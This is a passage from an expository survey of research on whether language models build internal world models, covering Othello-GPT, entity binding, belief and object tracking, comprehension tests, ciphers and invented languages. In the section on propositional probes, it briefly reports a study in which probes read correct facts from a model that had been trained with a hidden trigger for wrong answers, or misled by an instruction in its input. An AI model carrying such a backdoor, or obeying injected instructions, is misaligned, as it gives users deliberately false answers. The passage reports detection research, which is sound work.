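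*Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using language models in economics, exaggerates when it says that the implied map does not resemble the real one. About 80% of the routes used to draw that map were valid, and the program drew the valid ones on real streets. The map is better evidence that the network's errors are inconsistent with one another than that the network learned nothing about Manhattan.

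In the detour experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with another legal one while it was generating a route, always leaving some way to reach the destination. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so at a 1% chance about a third of routes of that length would contain a detour. Nearly as many routes failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make the network produce an invalid route.

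The network trained on random wandering still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were detours. It had failed the compression test for half of the states, so a network that fails that test is not always fragile. The training data probably explains much of the difference, because shortest routes contain no examples of a car recovering from a wrong turn, while random wandering contains many.

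The same contrast appeared when Vafa and colleagues tested the original Othello networks. The network trained on random games scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on all the measures, and still played legal games when forced to make unexpected moves. The network trained on expert games scored 0.00 on compression, and completed only 5% of its games legally when each move had a 10% chance of being replaced at random. Some of its low scores on distinction may reflect strategy, because it would give very little probability to legal moves that experts avoid, but strategy doesn't explain its illegal moves. The well-known Othello result therefore applies mainly to networks trained on millions of random games.

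### Orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict where things will be without having learned the laws that move them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) compare this to the history of astronomy. Kepler predicted the orbits of planets precisely from geometric patterns, and Newton later explained them with laws that also applied to many other problems. The researchers trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

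They then gave the network some further training to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The network's predictions were poor even for our own solar system. The researchers also used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. For one sample of solar systems, it found that the network's predicted forces were best described by cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and it found a different and equally meaningless formula for each of the other four samples. When they ran the same procedure on a model that had direct access to the masses and positions, it recovered Newton's law every time.

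One objection is that the test was unfair, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, so a list of positions doesn't reveal the mass or the force. The researchers partly addressed this by including two correct force values from each test orbit in the further training, so the network only had to learn how force changes with distance. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose paths do depend on both masses, and the network still failed to recover the law.

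So accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has found the simplest explanation for what it predicts. But the network didn't need to represent force to predict positions, and neither did Kepler. The study shows that the network did not organise what it learned around the quantities in Newton's theory. That would be harder than keeping track of a situation, and a network could fail to do it while still representing the planets' positions and movement.

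### World models or collections of local rules

Researchers who analysed Othello-GPT in 2024 thought it works out the state of the board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule might be that if the player moves on A4 while B4 holds an opponent's disc and C4 holds the player's own, B4 changes colour. The researchers could not rule out that the network also learned a single compact procedure. Vafa and colleagues cite this analysis as evidence of a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model.

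The network's design may partly explain this. A person can replay an Othello game move by move, updating the board each time. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need a layer for every move to do this within a single prediction. A game can have 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it has to compute the board in a few steps that each handle many squares at once. Applying many local rules in parallel may be a sensible way to do that, so the lack of a single general procedure doesn't by itself show that the network failed to learn the game.

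A model can track what happens in a story using a collection of local rules if those rules update a shared record. Suppose that a model has separate rules for "gave", "received" and "sold". If all three update the same record of who has the key, the model can use that record in every later prediction, including who can open the door and whom to ask for the key. If each rule instead directly predicts a likely next word, the model has no such record and will need new rules for each kind of question.

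The editing experiments suggest that Othello-GPT is more like the first model. Changing a single disc on its internal board changed the predicted moves to fit the edited position, even when that position can't occur in a real game. If the model's rules had led straight from lists of moves to predictions, there would have been no board to edit. A collection of rules that maintains a shared board is a world model for the purpose of tracking, although its rules may still fail in combinations that training did not cover.

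Vafa and colleagues have a different reason for doubting that Othello networks rely on the board. They trained their networks further on sets of 100 positions, each labelled 0 or 1 arbitrarily, except that identical boards always had the same label. A network that relied on the board should then make the same predictions for different move sequences that lead to the same board, and usually make different predictions for different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to use the board for new tasks.

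The networks did seem to use the set of legal next moves. They tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew the board incorrectly, but the legal moves on the drawn board frequently matched those on the real one. This makes sense for a network trained only to predict legal next moves, because tracking differences that don't affect those moves doesn't immediately improve its predictions.

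These findings conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to, partly because the tests measure different abilities. Editing shows whether a network uses a record for the task it was trained on, while further training shows whether it readily uses that record for something else. Nanda and colleagues needed about 100,000 games to train their linear probes, so a network could represent the board in its activations but not draw on it first when given only 100 examples of a new task. The studies also trained different networks. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that researchers have no agreed standard for testing world models, and that different tests can give different results. Following a story requires the ability that editing tests, and a chatbot answering unexpected questions about the story also needs some of the ability that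 further training tests.

### From small worlds to natural language

Othello-GPT was not given the rules of the game, and it predicted legal moves by tracking the state of the board, which the lists of moves determine but never mention. This is similar to how a reader keeps track of a key through a story. It counts against the objection that the network has learned only the form of a language, which a sceptic could make by treating the legal moves as a kind of grammar. It does not answer the objection about grounding, because the network has no connection to real discs on a real board.

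The Othello result shows that a network trained to predict the next token can form an internal record of a situation and use it to choose that token. A language model's training therefore doesn't by itself rule out the same ability. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) is similarly cautious, saying that a network trained to predict sufficiently varied text "may implicitly learn" a mixture of models of actions and their effects. It adds that further training on records of actions and their results can make a language model better at predicting consequences.

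The Othello results don't show whether a language model keeps such records, or for which situations. An Othello transcript is complete and accurate, and every token changes the board according to fixed rules, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of the situation and contains mistakes, jokes and lies. Othello training also constantly rewards keeping track of the board, because nearly every disc can affect which moves are legal. In a novel, the location of a key might affect only a few words in 300 pages. And the best Othello network was trained on 20 million games with the same board and rules, while a language model has to handle countless situations, many of which it encounters only once.

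The failures don't transfer directly to language models either. A network trained only on shortest routes has no other information about streets, whereas a language model has been trained on maps, travel guides and stories about people who got lost. Variety helped in the taxi experiments, where a network trained on random routes was far more robust than one trained on efficient routes. But human writing is in some ways more like the efficient routes, since people usually describe plausible events in familiar ways. A language model might therefore follow a typical story well but lose track when something unusual happens.

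Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" leaves only seat 3 for Carl. "Carl is in seat 3 and Ann is two seats away from him" describes the same arrangement, so the same statements can follow either set of clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats. But in the compression test, which also included puzzles that left some seats open, it treated equivalent sets of clues consistently only 21% of the time. The other seven models scored between 8% and 53%.

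Disagreeing about even one of five further statements counted as a failure, so these scores are lower than they would be if each answer were scored separately. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. But the puzzles were very simple, and some models that solved nearly all of them still gave different answers when the clues described the same seats differently. A test that checked only whether models solved the puzzles would not have shown this.

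## How models keep track of who did what in a described situation

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a model that tracks their meaning has to link each participant to the right role. Researchers call this binding. A model also needs binding to follow a story about several people. If Ann has the key and Bob has the map, the model has to link the key to Ann to work out who can open the door.

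### New combinations of familiar words

Early tests of this ability used small networks that learned only from the test's own examples. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one version, the training examples use most verbs in many combinations but "jump" almost only on its own. Anyone who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can work out "jump twice", but the recurrent networks of the time got at best about 1% of the new "jump" commands right.

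COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, tests whether a network can translate English sentences into logical formulas that specify who did what. Some nouns appear only as subjects in training but as objects in the test. For example, a network might train on a sentence in which a hedgehog eats a cake, then have to translate one in which a baby likes the hedgehog. Networks scored 96% to 99% on sentences like those in training, but only 16% to 35% on the new combinations.

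Later work largely overcame these failures. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues gave a large language model 14 examples that included breaking commands into simpler ones, and the model solved at least 99% of SCAN. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on many small tasks in which words kept changing their meanings, so memorising a word's meaning didn't help. The transformer made errors on fewer than 1% of the tests with held-out words, but it still failed when the outputs had to be longer or more deeply nested than in training.

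So the early failures came partly from how researchers trained the networks. The tests are less informative about large language models, because ordinary text contains "jump" in so many combinations that none are really held out. Looking inside the models gives better evidence of how they bind new people to new facts.

### Swapping the labels that link people to places

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, tested models with short texts, such as one where Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer "Bangkok" when asked where Bob lives, a model has to know Thailand's capital and link Bob to Thailand rather than France.

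They proposed that the model gives each pair a shared label, which it adds to the activations at both words:

activation at "France" = v(France) + c₁

activation at "Thailand" = v(Thailand) + c₂

Here v encodes the country, and c₁ and c₂ are the labels. The activations at "Alice" and "Bob" contain the labels b₁ and b₂, which match c₁ and c₂ respectively. When a question mentions Bob, the model selects the country whose label matches his.

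If this is right, changing only the labels should change who lives where:

1. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the first country over many texts, did the same for the second country, and subtracted one average from the other. Which countries the texts mention averages out, leaving d = c₂ − c₁.
2. They ran LLaMA 30B, a language model from 2023, on the text about Alice and Bob.
3. They added d to the activations at "France", which turns c₁ into c₂, and subtracted d at "Thailand", which turns c₂ into c₁. The text itself stayed the same.
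4. They asked where each person lives. Bob's label now matched the one at "France", so the model favoured "Paris" for Bob and "Bangkok" for Alice.

The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer, after a correction for its general preference for some answers over others.

| Labels swapped | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
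| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of labels restored the original answers, which would be very surprising if the edits had only damaged the activations. Adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Feng and Steinhardt also swapped the two names' positions in the model's internal information about where words were. The answers barely changed, so the model was not just matching words that were close together.

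The labels even worked across tasks. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels in texts about three people, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, with labels from other texts. Accuracy was 87% with labels from texts that listed all the people before any of the countries, 71% with labels from texts about coloured shapes, and only 47% with labels from a task with longer answers. The model solved one question-answering task by a different method.

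A later paper, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), tested nine models on ten binding tasks and found that looking up a pair by its place in the sequence works well near the beginning and end of a text but is unreliable in the middle. The models supplement this method with the identity of the partner word and a direct pointer to the answer.

Shared labels also don't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog." Both words belong to the same event in either sentence, so they could have the same label whoever did the biting. This problem doesn't arise in Feng and Steinhardt's tasks, which match people with the countries they live in, because only the person can be the resident.

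Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, looked for participants' roles in the activations of four models. Sentences with similar grammar had more similar activations, but it made little difference whether the participants kept or exchanged roles. People's judgments of similarity do depend on roles. The study also found little evidence of role information in any subset of the units it examined. However, some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, clearly distinguished the roles regardless of grammar. The evidence is mixed because a few heads could be enough to produce the right answer, but roles influence the models' overall representations less than they influence people's judgments.

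### Facts inside the model when the answer is wrong

In a follow-up study, *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used binding to read whole statements from a model's activations. Given the text "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", their method should return LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

Separate probes first look for names, countries, occupations and foods at each token. For each country, occupation or food they find, a program then compares the part of its activations that encodes binding with the same part of each name's activations, and picks the closest match. The program can combine any name with any country, so no probe has to learn every possible statement.

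Each text described two people, with three facts about each. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on texts that followed a simple template, then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same kinds of facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. They scored the results with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of statements found in both the story and the probes' output by the number found in either. If a story contains six facts and the probes get five right and one wrong, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. The probes scored within 10% of the score from prompting the model directly.

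Feng and colleagues also tested the probes in three settings where the model tended to answer wrongly: an instruction in the text misled it, training had given it a hidden trigger for wrong answers, or gender stereotypes distorted its answers. In all three, the statements that the probes recovered were more faithful to the text than the model's answers. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison for gender. Asking the model directly worked well when the facts fitted a stereotype, such as a female nurse, but accuracy fell substantially when they didn't. Reading the activations was more robust, and a newer method of reading them did better still.

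In these cases, the model had the right information but didn't use it for its answer. Critics of language models usually suspect the reverse, that a model can answer fluently and correctly without any internal record of the situation. Still, an accurate record that doesn't affect the answer isn't enough to count as tracking meaning. The test was also fairly easy, because nothing in the stories changed and, with only two names to choose from, the program would link a country to the right person half the time by guessing.

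### What each character believes

A sentence about what someone thinks can be true even when the thought is false. If Ann takes the key out of the drawer while Bob is away, "Bob thinks the key is in the drawer" can still be true. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama 3 70B tracks such beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills a container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla thinks is in her container, the model should answer "coffee". If Bob couldn't see her fill it, the correct answer about what he thinks it contains is "unknown", as the model was instructed to answer in such cases.

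To find out how the model links Carla to coffee, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla acts first and fills her container with tea. They then ran the model on the first story, but replaced its activations at the last token of the question with those from the second story. When the replacements came from a layer after the 56th of the model's 80, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", because by then the activations represented the drink itself.

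Copying from layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", which is wrong for Carla in both stories. This makes sense if those layers encode which drink to look up rather than the drink itself. In the second story, Carla's drink is the first one mentioned. The model applied that position to the first story, where the first drink is beer.

Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. While reading the story, the model stores a label at each drink that identifies the character and the container. The question supplies matching labels, which the model uses to find the drink's position and then the drink. The model uses order of mention, a feature of the wording, only to locate the drink. When the story mentions Carla first, the order changes but the model still finds her drink.

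The model needs another step when the story says whether one character can see the other. Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a story in which the character couldn't see what the other did, and replaced the activations at the sentence about visibility with those from a story in which the character could. Doing this at layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. After layer 31, replacing the activations at the question had the same effect. In the layers between, neither replacement worked alone, but doing both together did, which suggests that the model was comparing the two sets of activations.

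This is unusually detailed evidence that a model computes an answer from the situation in a story. The researchers used only 80 stories that the model had already answered correctly, so their results explain how it succeeds but not how often. The main experiments also used two characters and a fixed template, although Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in a separate set of stories.

### Following objects as they move

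A model also has to keep track of changes, such as Ann giving the key away. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether BART and T5 represent such changes. Some of their texts described the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions such as draining one of them. Using a probe, they read a beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that had first described it. Those activations could reflect later events because both models process the whole text, in both directions, before writing anything.

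Li, Nye and Andreas also edited these states. They combined activations from a text that emptied one beaker with activations from a text that emptied another, so that both beakers should be empty. The instructions the model wrote next tended to fit this combined situation. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), however, tests models' predictions instead of using probes, and concludes that the models either didn't capture the situation or didn't use it. Giving models the true situation during training improved both their tracking and the text they wrote.

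Chatbots usually process text from left to right, so their activations at "Ann has the key" can't change when the text later says she gave it away. To track who has the key, a chatbot could update a record after each event, or work out the answer from the earlier text only when asked.

In 2023, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster tested whether language models can keep track of objects as a text describes changes to them. The text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes someone adding, removing and moving objects, and the model has to say what is in one of the boxes. Among the models tested without extra training, only GPT-3.5 models, whose training included a lot of code, could follow several changes to some extent. Later work confirmed that training on code helps, which is plausible because following a program often requires tracking variables as their values change.

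Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, investigated how models solve this task. At the last word before CodeLlama 13B named the contents of a box, they used probes to look for the location of every object mentioned in the text. These probes were right less than 30% of the time. Probes that only had to detect whether an object was in the box in question reached almost 90%, where guessing gives about 50%. The team also looked for updated contents at the words describing each change and didn't find them. Failed probes aren't conclusive, but these results suggest that the model collects the information it needs when asked about a box, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes.

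A model that looks back in this way can still track meaning, just as someone can answer a question about a story by rereading it. Whether it does depends on how well it combines the events. Adding an object works much like binding people to countries, but removal is cruder. CodeLlama marks the word "jar" as removed without reliably linking the mark to a particular box. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark at the object's name, the model named the removed object again, which did not happen when they erased it at the box's number.

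The original test couldn't reveal this shortcut because each object appeared in only one box, so removing the jar from that box gave the same answer as removing it everywhere. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations in which the shortcut should fail. The table shows how often models wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
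| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The text about the hat is confusing because nobody can remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it, and a reader might reasonably assume that the writer meant Box 3. But the text about the pills is clear, and even the larger model failed on more than a quarter of such texts. This is strong evidence that the models were partly following a rule about words. Erasing the mark at a single layer restored the pill in about three quarters of the failures, so the mark also accounts for many of the errors. The larger model almost always handled the peach correctly, so it had learned to account for the order of events in that case.

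### Simple questions that models got wrong

Evidence from inside a model often comes from stories that the model already handles well. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) instead asked seven models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemini, 40 questions about who did what. In one item, the models read that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and were asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. Every item used common verbs and named three or five people. The researchers asked each question three times with no limit on the answer's length and three times requesting a one-word answer. They gave the same items to 400 people.

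GPT-4 answered 83% of the questions correctly, and Llama 2 and Falcon each answered 66% correctly. The other four models did no better than guessing, while people scored around 90%. The models were also inconsistent. Even Falcon, the most stable, gave the same answer all three times on only 83% of the questions, and Bard did so on 66%. Given the sentence "John read to himself, Anthony and Franck", Gemini wrongly replied that it was impossible to tell whether anyone had read to Franck. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lack a real understanding of language.

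In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) dispute this conclusion. Their first objection is to the questions. In one item, Steve hugs Molly and Molly kisses Donna, and the question is whether anyone kissed Molly. The expected answer is "no", but the text doesn't rule out that Donna kissed her back. Rakshit and colleagues point out that 40% of the questions involve actions that people often return, such as kissing and greeting. People also made more mistakes on these questions.

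"The text doesn't say" is the more accurate answer to some of these questions, so marking it wrong is a serious problem for a test of meaning. Mistral's model once answered that there wasn't enough information to tell whether Molly had hugged John, and the original study counted this as an error. Rakshit and colleagues had new participants judge all 840 of the longer replies. Using a standard of 80% agreement, they found that 191 replies originally marked wrong were right and 54 marked right were wrong. The participants fell short of that agreement on more than a third of the replies, so the exact accuracy of the longer replies is uncertain.

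Rakshit and colleagues also repeated the test with 120 people. Those who could see the text and the question together scored 85%, close to GPT-4's overall score in the original study. Those who had to answer after the text disappeared scored 73%. The first group seems the fairer comparison, because a model can also use the whole text while it answers. The researchers consider the second group fairer, because people normally understand language as they receive it.

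Llama 2's probabilities provide a stronger reply. Rakshit and colleagues compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after each of the 40 questions, and the expected answer was always more probable. Only two thirds of Llama 2's written answers had been right, so the original test underestimated the information in its probabilities. The wrong written answers still matter, because they are what users read.

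Newer models also do much better in their written answers. In December 2025 Rakshit and colleagues gave the same questions to o1-mini and GPT-5, two OpenAI models that work through intermediate steps before answering, and both scored 100%. GPT-5 may have learned some of the answers in training, since the questions were public before its release. Working through steps may also account for much of the improvement. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out intermediate steps helps because the model then has to follow changes only over short stretches of text.

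### Negation

Dentella and colleagues left negation out of their statements because earlier research had found that it lowers models' accuracy, as in BERT's predictions about robins. Negation is difficult because the words around "not" still make the same continuations likely.

Removing an object from a box raises a similar difficulty, because the text has to mention the object to say that it is gone. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a sentence about removal raised the scores of most objects in the text, sometimes even the removed one. The model left the removed object out because its score rose less than the others. If a model handled "not" the same way, the sentence "The key is not with Bob, but the map is" might make "Bob" a less likely answer to both "Who has the key?" and "Who has the map?" This is only a guess, but it suggests a useful test, because a model that simply made the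 name after "not" less likely would get the key right and the map wrong. GPT-5's perfect score doesn't rule out this mistake, because none of the 40 items contained a negated statement.

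## Following instructions when the correct answer is unlikely text

Correct answers are usually also likely text, so a right answer seldom shows how a model reached it. A model that names Paris as the capital of France may be using the meaning of the question, or it may be producing the word that usually follows such questions. To tell these apart, researchers write instructions whose correct answer would be very improbable as ordinary text. An instruction can't be true or false, but its meaning determines what counts as carrying it out. If a model carries out an instruction when familiar wording suggests a different answer, it can't be relying on familiar wording alone.

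### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested language models on tasks with only one correct answer, such as decoding a shift cipher. The cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so with a shift of 13, "own" becomes "bja". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, so a program that simply followed the instruction would do equally well on every sentence.

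The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, including "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less likely versions by swapping in odd words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and very unlikely ones by shuffling the words of those versions ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. It also reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a normal sentence, but only 53% of the time when the answer was a jumble.

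GPT-4 ran at temperature 0 in these tests, which amounts to greedy decoding, so its preference for likely sentences must lie in the scores.

McCoy and colleagues explain the preference with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | ciphertext) ∝ P(ciphertext | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the letters, and the second measures how likely the answer is as ordinary text. Suppose a message ends with "a bridge of their bjy". The last word decodes to "owl", since "own" would be encoded as "bja". For a model that knows the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for "own", so it makes no difference how common the two words are.

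But suppose the model's decoding of the cipher is slightly uncertain, so that it gives "bjy" a probability of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.05 if it is "own". Suppose also that "own" has a probability of 0.3 at the end of that sentence and "owl" only 0.00001. With these invented numbers, the products are 0.000009 for "owl" and 0.015 for "own", so the wrong word scores more than 1,600 times higher. GPT-4 made exactly this mistake with a sentence ending in "owl". McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they computed the two factors, not that they do compute them.

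GPT-4 also changed "otters" to "others", and "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility". Nearly every letter in these answers is right, so they depend on the message as well as on which wordings are common. People correct apparent typos similarly. Lower accuracy on unlikely sentences is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-4 disregarded the instruction.

GPT-4's results on rarer ciphers are more damaging. On ordinary sentences, it decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Anyone who understands how to move letters back three places can also move them back two. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three shifts most common on the web (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% on all the others. With a shift of 10, it turned a sentence about a university professor into the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

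Sorting gave a similar result. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions far less often. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common in text, and GPT-4 scored 82% on one and 80% on the other. These answers, given without intermediate steps, suggest that GPT-4 had learned some particular tasks much better than the general instructions that cover them.

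### What reasoning steps changed

These scores are now out of date, and McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some versions of the tasks would be harder for language models than others, not that the tasks were impossible. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested GPT-4 when it wrote out its steps. Its performance on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters showed that it had the abilities needed to decode shift ciphers almost perfectly. With letters, its accuracy still rose with the probability of the answer. Accuracy also fell as the shift grew, as expected if each extra step adds a chance of error, but it jumped at a shift of 13, probably because GPT-4 had memorised that cipher.

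A larger change came with o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 that works through hidden reasoning steps before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests with o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On the cipher with a shift of 13, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. o1 scored much higher than GPT-4, but its gap between the most and least likely answers was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

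The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, however. GPT-4 had correctly formed words from the first letters of the words in a list 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. o1 succeeded 100% and 99.9% of the time. Some differences returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse order. When the answer was an unlikely sentence, it was better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12. It also tended to use more hidden tokens when the answer was unlikely, even on tasks where it usually succeeded.

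The improvement on rare tasks matters more to the question of meaning than the gap that remained. A model can understand an instruction and still make more mistakes when the correct answer is unlikely text. But a model that handles "first letter" and fails at "second letter" has a poor grasp of the instruction, and o1 no longer had that problem in the simpler tests.

Other tests show that models continued to struggle with unusual strings. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded at most 36% of a "natural" set of messages with a shift of 12, and at most 20% of a "random" set. *CipherBank* (2025), whose tests included the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, found that models often got names wrong in two harder ciphers. Context gives little help with a name, so a model that repairs its decoding by guessing likely words would fail there. *Frontier Language Models Struggle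 to Copy* (2026) gives models an even simpler task, copying a string made up of two symbols, such as zeros and ones. Failures at copying may have nothing to do with a preference for likely text, though, because a model can lose its place in a long string.

### Invented languages described without examples

A cipher tests whether a model can apply a rule to letters. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used rules that also involve grammar and word meanings. They described invented languages in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and asked models to write in them. They were arguing against the strong reading of the parrot slogan, which holds that statistics about which symbols occur together explain everything that models write.

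This preprint covers seven rules, with more to follow. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 70B, and Qwen3, running Qwen3 both with and without a mode that writes out its reasoning first. Llama was a base model, meaning it had been pretrained but not post-trained. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule at a temperature of 0.7, from prompts with slightly different wordings. None of these models is among the best of 2026, but the researchers wanted systems simple enough that success would be informative.

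They also looked for signs that the models had seen the rules before, by searching eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers. They found only a paraphrase of one instruction, in unrelated documents. The training data of GPT-4o and Qwen are not public, so this check is indirect for them, but the models are unlikely to have memorised such peculiar languages.

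### Using strange letters and merely reading them

One family of rules involved letter pairs that are very rare in English, such as "qw" and "jx". The first prompt asked for an ordinary English story. The second listed the rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary story, and the third presented them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models simply repeat what appears in a prompt, the last two prompts should produce similar amounts of the rare pairs. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list.

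| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, ordinary story | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Llama (base) | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Qwen's low score with reasoning on is misleading because its written reasoning is in English. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the score rose to 62.9%. Llama failed this test because its output did not reliably differ between the last two conditions. However, Llama may have been able to follow the rule but not taken the prompt as a request to do so, since a base model continues text, and a description of a language on the web is not always followed by a story in that language.

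In the other settings, the effect of the rare pairs depended on whether the prompt said to use them. This rules out simple repetition as the main explanation. But the measure only counts letter pairs, so a page of random "qw" and "jx" would score as well as a real story, and the result doesn't show that the invented text is meaningful. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts also differed in other ways.

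### Adding a verb that doesn't belong

Two other rules required the models to add an irrelevant second verb to every main verb and mark the added verb with "-qw". The stricter rule also emphasized that the added verb should be unrelated to the first and feel random. Under the milder rule, a model might write "Ann opens unlockqw the door", and under the stricter one, "Ann opens boilqw the door". The stricter rule goes against a strong pattern in English, where verbs that appear close together usually have related meanings.

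Zimmerman and colleagues measured how related two words were using cosine similarity, which compares the lists of numbers that represent them. It is close to 1 for words with very similar representations and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In all five settings, including Llama, the paired verbs were less similar under the stricter rule. The models therefore responded to an instruction about how two words' meanings should relate, without being told which words to choose.

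This is better evidence than the stories, although a model could satisfy the stricter rule by picking any verb at random. It would still have to follow the request for randomness, but it would not need to work out what the first verb meant. The models also marked fewer verbs correctly under the stricter rule, so the comparison covers unequal numbers of pairs.

### Translating between two unfamiliar systems

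The translation rules are the hardest to satisfy by accident, because the researchers could compare each output with a correct answer. One rule combined about 15 instructions about vocabulary, word order and grammar. In the first of its two languages, "-qw" marks the past tense, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A translator who copies "-jx" from the first language into the second therefore turns a present-tense statement into a past-tense one.

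The other translation rule combined about 17 instructions and replaced words with digits and punctuation. The correct output shared no characters with the prompt. For example, the prompt used "two" where the answer needed "2". The model also had to track family relationships and possession, such as whose mother has the cat.

In all five settings, translations of the first kind were closer to the correct answer than random strings were. This is a weak test, because a model could pass it by putting plausible word endings in roughly the right places, even if it got every tense wrong. A stricter test would use translations that follow every instruction except one, such as the instruction to change tense endings, as the comparison.

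The second rule separated the models much more clearly. Zimmerman and colleagues compared short runs of characters in each output with those in the correct answer, using a scale where 1 is best. The median score was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning on, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for both OLMo and Llama. Qwen did far worse with reasoning off, although its parameters were the same. Writing out intermediate steps evidently made a large difference, as it had for ciphers.

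With reasoning on, Qwen sometimes produced a translation that matched the correct answer exactly. These matches are the study's strongest evidence, because ordinary letter and word frequencies are extremely unlikely to produce a sentence that follows so many unusual instructions at once.

### Whether learned patterns explain the successes

Zimmerman and colleagues call their result an existence proof. They claim that some language models sometimes produce text because of what an instruction means. A few clear successes are enough to support that claim, and failures by other models don't refute it. The claim doesn't cover how often a chatbot follows meaning in everyday use.

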